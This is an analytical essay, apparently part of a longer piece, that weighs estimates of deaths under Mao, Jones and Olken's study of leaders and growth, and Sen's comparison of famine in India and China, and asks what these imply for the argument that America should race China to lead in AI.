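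### Autocrats and economic growth

Catastrophes are too rare for much statistical analysis, but economists can study how much individual rulers matter by looking at growth. Comparing growth under different rulers is misleading, because a bad economy can bring a ruler down. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying 57 leaders who died in office of illness or accident between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy, so if growth changes unusually sharply afterwards, the change of leader probably caused it.

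Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each of 57 leaders' deaths with the five years after. Growth changed more than it normally did in those countries. When they repeated the test with the dates moved back five or six years, the effect disappeared. In autocracies, replacing a leader with one better by one standard deviation raised growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. They found no effect in democracies, but few of the 57 leaders led democracies, so the test could have missed a small one.

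Across all 57 deaths, growth was about as likely to rise as to fall, and the average change was almost exactly zero. This supports the claim that autocracy widens the spread of outcomes without necessarily worsening the average. China illustrates both ends of that spread, with growth of 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards, by Jones and Olken's figures. *Leader Value Added*, a later study of individual rulers, lists Deng, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Paul Kagame of Rwanda as leaders whose supporters cite fast growth to justify their rule.

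Among autocracies, the study found that leaders mattered most where there were no political parties, and it found no effect where parties existed. This is encouraging for China, since a ruling party may restrain its leader, or at least make his successor more like him. But a party restrains its leader only while its members can refuse him, and Mao is one of the study's most dramatic cases even though his party had millions of members.

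Growth is also an imperfect stand-in for catastrophe. A ruler can slow the economy for decades without killing anyone, and comparing ordinary autocrats with bad ones is little help in estimating the chance of another Great Leap. Jones and Olken looked for changes in wars after leaders died and found none, but they warn that wars were too rare in their sample for the test to be reliable. A similar test for famines and purges would be even less reliable.

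### China before 1949

China had terrible disasters long before the Communists took power. The World Peace Foundation estimates that the northern famine of 1876–79 killed 9.5 million people and that the famine of 1928–30 killed 10 million. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 and the Japanese invasion of 1937 together killed tens of millions more. Someone using the century before 1949 as a baseline would expect a catastrophe at least every twenty years or so, and might credit the party with an improvement.

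Those disasters had different causes, though. Drought started both famines, and in 1928 warlords were fighting over a country with no effective government. The famine of 1959 came in peacetime, under a government strong enough to collect a quarter of the harvest. Johnson argues that Chinese governments had been good at famine relief for centuries. The eighteenth-century Qing emperors, for example, kept large public granaries for bad years. Johnson also argues that a normal modern state could have handled the floods and droughts of the late 1950s.

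Ending the civil wars probably removed a major cause of mass death, and the party deserves credit for that. But a state too weak to help people gave way to one strong enough to take their grain, and AI might increase the danger from such a strong state.

Famine has also become rare almost everywhere. Ó Gráda (2007), in *The Ripple that Drowns?*, explains that when crops fail today, public action, markets and food aid usually limit the deaths, and that the major famines that still occur tend to be man-made. Part of China's calm since 1976 therefore reflects this worldwide change rather than Mao's death or Deng's reforms.

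### India, Britain and Sen's comparison

India is the most useful comparison, because in 1949 it was also huge, rural and very poor. Between 1858 and 1947, under British rule, it had at least four famines that each killed a million people or more. That is a rate of about 4.5% a year, not far below the rate under Mao. The famine of 1876–78 killed 6.1 million people by the World Peace Foundation's count. Drought began most of these famines, but the colonial government's decisions made them deadlier. The last, in Bengal in 1943, killed about 3 million people during a war, when the harvest was not especially bad.

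A government that answers to its voters can still let people without votes starve. Britain had a parliament and a free press, but neither Indians under its rule nor most of the Irish could vote its government out of office. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s.

Independent India has had no famine on that scale. In The New York Review of Books, the economist Amartya Sen described how public action stopped droughts and floods from turning into famines in Bihar, Maharashtra and West Bengal. He argues that a government facing elections and a free press soon hears that people are hungry and suffers politically if it ignores them. Mao's government faced neither elections nor a free press. It kept exporting grain in 1960, and villagers often did not know that anyone outside their own district was starving.

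People who cite Sen against China tend to leave out the second half of the comparison. By the 1980s, India's normal death rate was 12 per thousand and China's was 7. In *Hunger and Public Action*, Drèze and Sen applied that difference to India's population of 781 million and got 3.9 million extra deaths a year. At that rate, India had as many extra deaths every eight years as China had in the whole famine. Much of China's advantage dated from Mao's time. The demographer Judith Banister, who accepts the usual famine toll, found that by 1973–75 people in China lived longer on average than people in South Asia, Africa or the Middle East. Monthly Review's *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?*, which disputes that toll, accurately cites her on this point.

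India's ordinary, unreported deaths added up to more than the deaths from China's catastrophe, which is a serious challenge to judging governments by their tail risk. A poor person choosing where to be born in 1950 might reasonably have chosen China, even with the famine.

The calculation treats two kinds of failure as equal. India's government did not provide clinics and clean water as well as China's did, whereas China's government took food from people who were starving. China also did not need a famine to get its clinics, since it cut its death rate sharply both before 1958 and after 1961. The best policy would have combined China's public health system with India's free press.

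For a forecast about AI, Sen's explanation of why India avoided famine matters more than the death toll. If elections and a free press prevent catastrophes by holding leaders accountable for them, a leader who can ignore or silence everyone removes that protection in any country. But the comparison between India and China is also a reason not to assume that a country that avoids catastrophes is governed well.

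### Where "40 to 80 million" comes from

Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead in AI, quotes estimates of 40 to 80 million victims of Mao's rule. A simple way to test this range is to add up the separate estimates.

| Cause | Low estimate (millions) | High estimate (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward famine | 18 | 32.5 |
| Cultural Revolution | 1.1 | 1.6 |
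| Land reform and counter-revolutionary campaigns | 1 | 5 |
| Prisons and labour camps | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 23 | 45 |

Frank Dikötter's estimate of 45 million famine deaths would raise the upper total to about 58 million. So 40 million is defensible and near the top of the range, but 80 million is too high.

The prison estimate is the weakest in the table. According to Facts and Details' *Death Under Mao*, scholars reached 3 to 6 million deaths by assuming that between 5% and 10% of prisoners died. Those percentages give that range if 60 million people passed through the camps, as Harry Wu, a former political prisoner, estimated for the whole period since 1949. Some of these prisoners starved during the famine, so the table may count them twice.

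Johnson's total is about 42.5 million deaths, with 40 million from the famine, 1.5 million from the Cultural Revolution and 1 million from the other campaigns. The historian Daniel Leese gave him figures that add up to about 35 million. Almost all of the difference is in the famine estimates.

The 80 million figure spread through newspapers in 1994. The Moscow Times' *Reports Tell Horror of Mao's Policies* attributes it to Chen Yizi, a Chinese scholar then at Princeton, who estimated 43 million deaths in the famine and 80 million from all of Mao's policies. Later that year, Duff-Brown (1994) repeated "up to 80 million" in *Mao Tse-tung* for the Associated Press. Chen's total implies 37 million deaths outside the famine, about three times the highest estimates in the table.

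R. J. Rummel's total has the same problem. His first count of about 35 million deaths excluded the famine. According to *Communist Body Count*, a page on a personal website, he later read a biography of Mao by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, decided that the government was directly responsible for the famine, and added 38 million. Johnson writes that historians disregard Rummel's work as polemical and that few take the biography seriously.

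Aschenbrenner's argument depends little on the exact death toll. Even 23 million deaths would be among the worst records of any government, and a larger total would not strengthen the argument much. The number of people who died in 1960 helps estimate how bad a future catastrophe might be, but not how likely one is.

### Compared with what

Critics of the argument reply that America's record is bad too. The United States practised slavery until 1865 and drove Native Americans from most of their land. Since 1949 it has had no catastrophe at home, but it has fought in two wars abroad, in Korea and Vietnam, that each killed more than a million people. If partly causing a war counts as causing a catastrophe, America has caused two in 77 years, the same number as China under Mao.

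That comparison is unfair to America in some ways. North Korea started the Korean War with Stalin's and Mao's approval, and China sent its own army, so the war belongs on China's list as well. Several governments shared responsibility for the deaths in Vietnam. Even so, the comparison shows how much the result depends on whether the count includes foreigners. American voters turned against the Vietnam War, but Congress didn't cut off funding until 1973, eight years after the first combat troops arrived. Mao began to retreat from the Great Leap about two years after he first learned that people were starving.

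A country with far better AI than any other would have power over many people who could not vote in its elections. Sen's explanation gives those people little reason to feel safe, whichever country it is.

The critics also say that someone could capture American power. A president might use obedient AI to get around Congress and the courts, or the head of an AI company might do so first. They argue that even in a democracy, whoever holds office when the technology arrives will control it, and that elections favour people who want power. A democracy with a 99% chance of surviving each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

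The two-state model helps locate this disagreement. Mao's record is evidence about the danger of an unchecked leader, and an unchecked American leader would not obviously be much safer unless communist doctrine is a large part of the danger. America's advantage is that it is less likely to get such a leader. With the same rates for both countries, the risk over 20 years is 43% for China if the chance of an unchecked leader is 50%, and 13% for America if the chance is 5%. If the American chance is 25%, the risk is 26%.

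A 5% chance seems easier to defend than 25% while American courts, states, newspapers and elections still work, and China has already lost most of the equivalent constraints. But the Mao years cannot settle that number, because it depends on how well American institutions would withstand AI, and no country has any record of that.

### What this adds to a case for racing

An estimate of this kind can supply only one of the numbers needed in an argument for racing, which is how much worse the world would be if China led in AI instead of the United States. The argument also depends on other estimates, such as how much racing would improve America's chances and what new dangers racing would create.

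Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 43% if China leads and 13% if America does, and that racing raises the chance of an American lead from 70% to 80%. Racing then lowers the overall risk by 3 percentage points. It does more harm than good if it adds more than 3 points to the risk that someone loses control of an advanced AI or that the rivalry leads to war. With the lower unchecked rate of 2.4%, drawn from communist dictators as a group, the benefit shrinks to about 1.3 points.

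Aschenbrenner accepts that racing has this drawback. He thinks the greatest danger comes from a close race, in which neither side dares to slow down. He wants America to have a large enough lead to spend perhaps six months on safety at a critical moment. His argument therefore works only if racing produces a comfortable lead. If China responds by speeding up, both countries could take more risks without changing who is ahead.

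The evidence also doesn't fully match the danger he describes. Mao's victims were almost all Chinese people who died under his own government. An American lead of a year or two would not stop Beijing from using somewhat older AI to watch its citizens and replace its police. The lead would protect people in China only if Washington used it to restrain the party, which could start a war. The stronger case for racing is that a Chinese leader with superintelligence could impose his rule on other countries, but Mao's record at home is only indirect evidence for that.

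The same estimate could support an agreement that prevented any one person in either country from commanding such systems alone. Aschenbrenner considers this kind of arms control unstable because a country that broke the agreement could gain a decisive lead within months. The choice between a treaty and a race depends more on whether inspectors could detect a violation in time than on whether Mao's policies killed 23 million people or 45 million.
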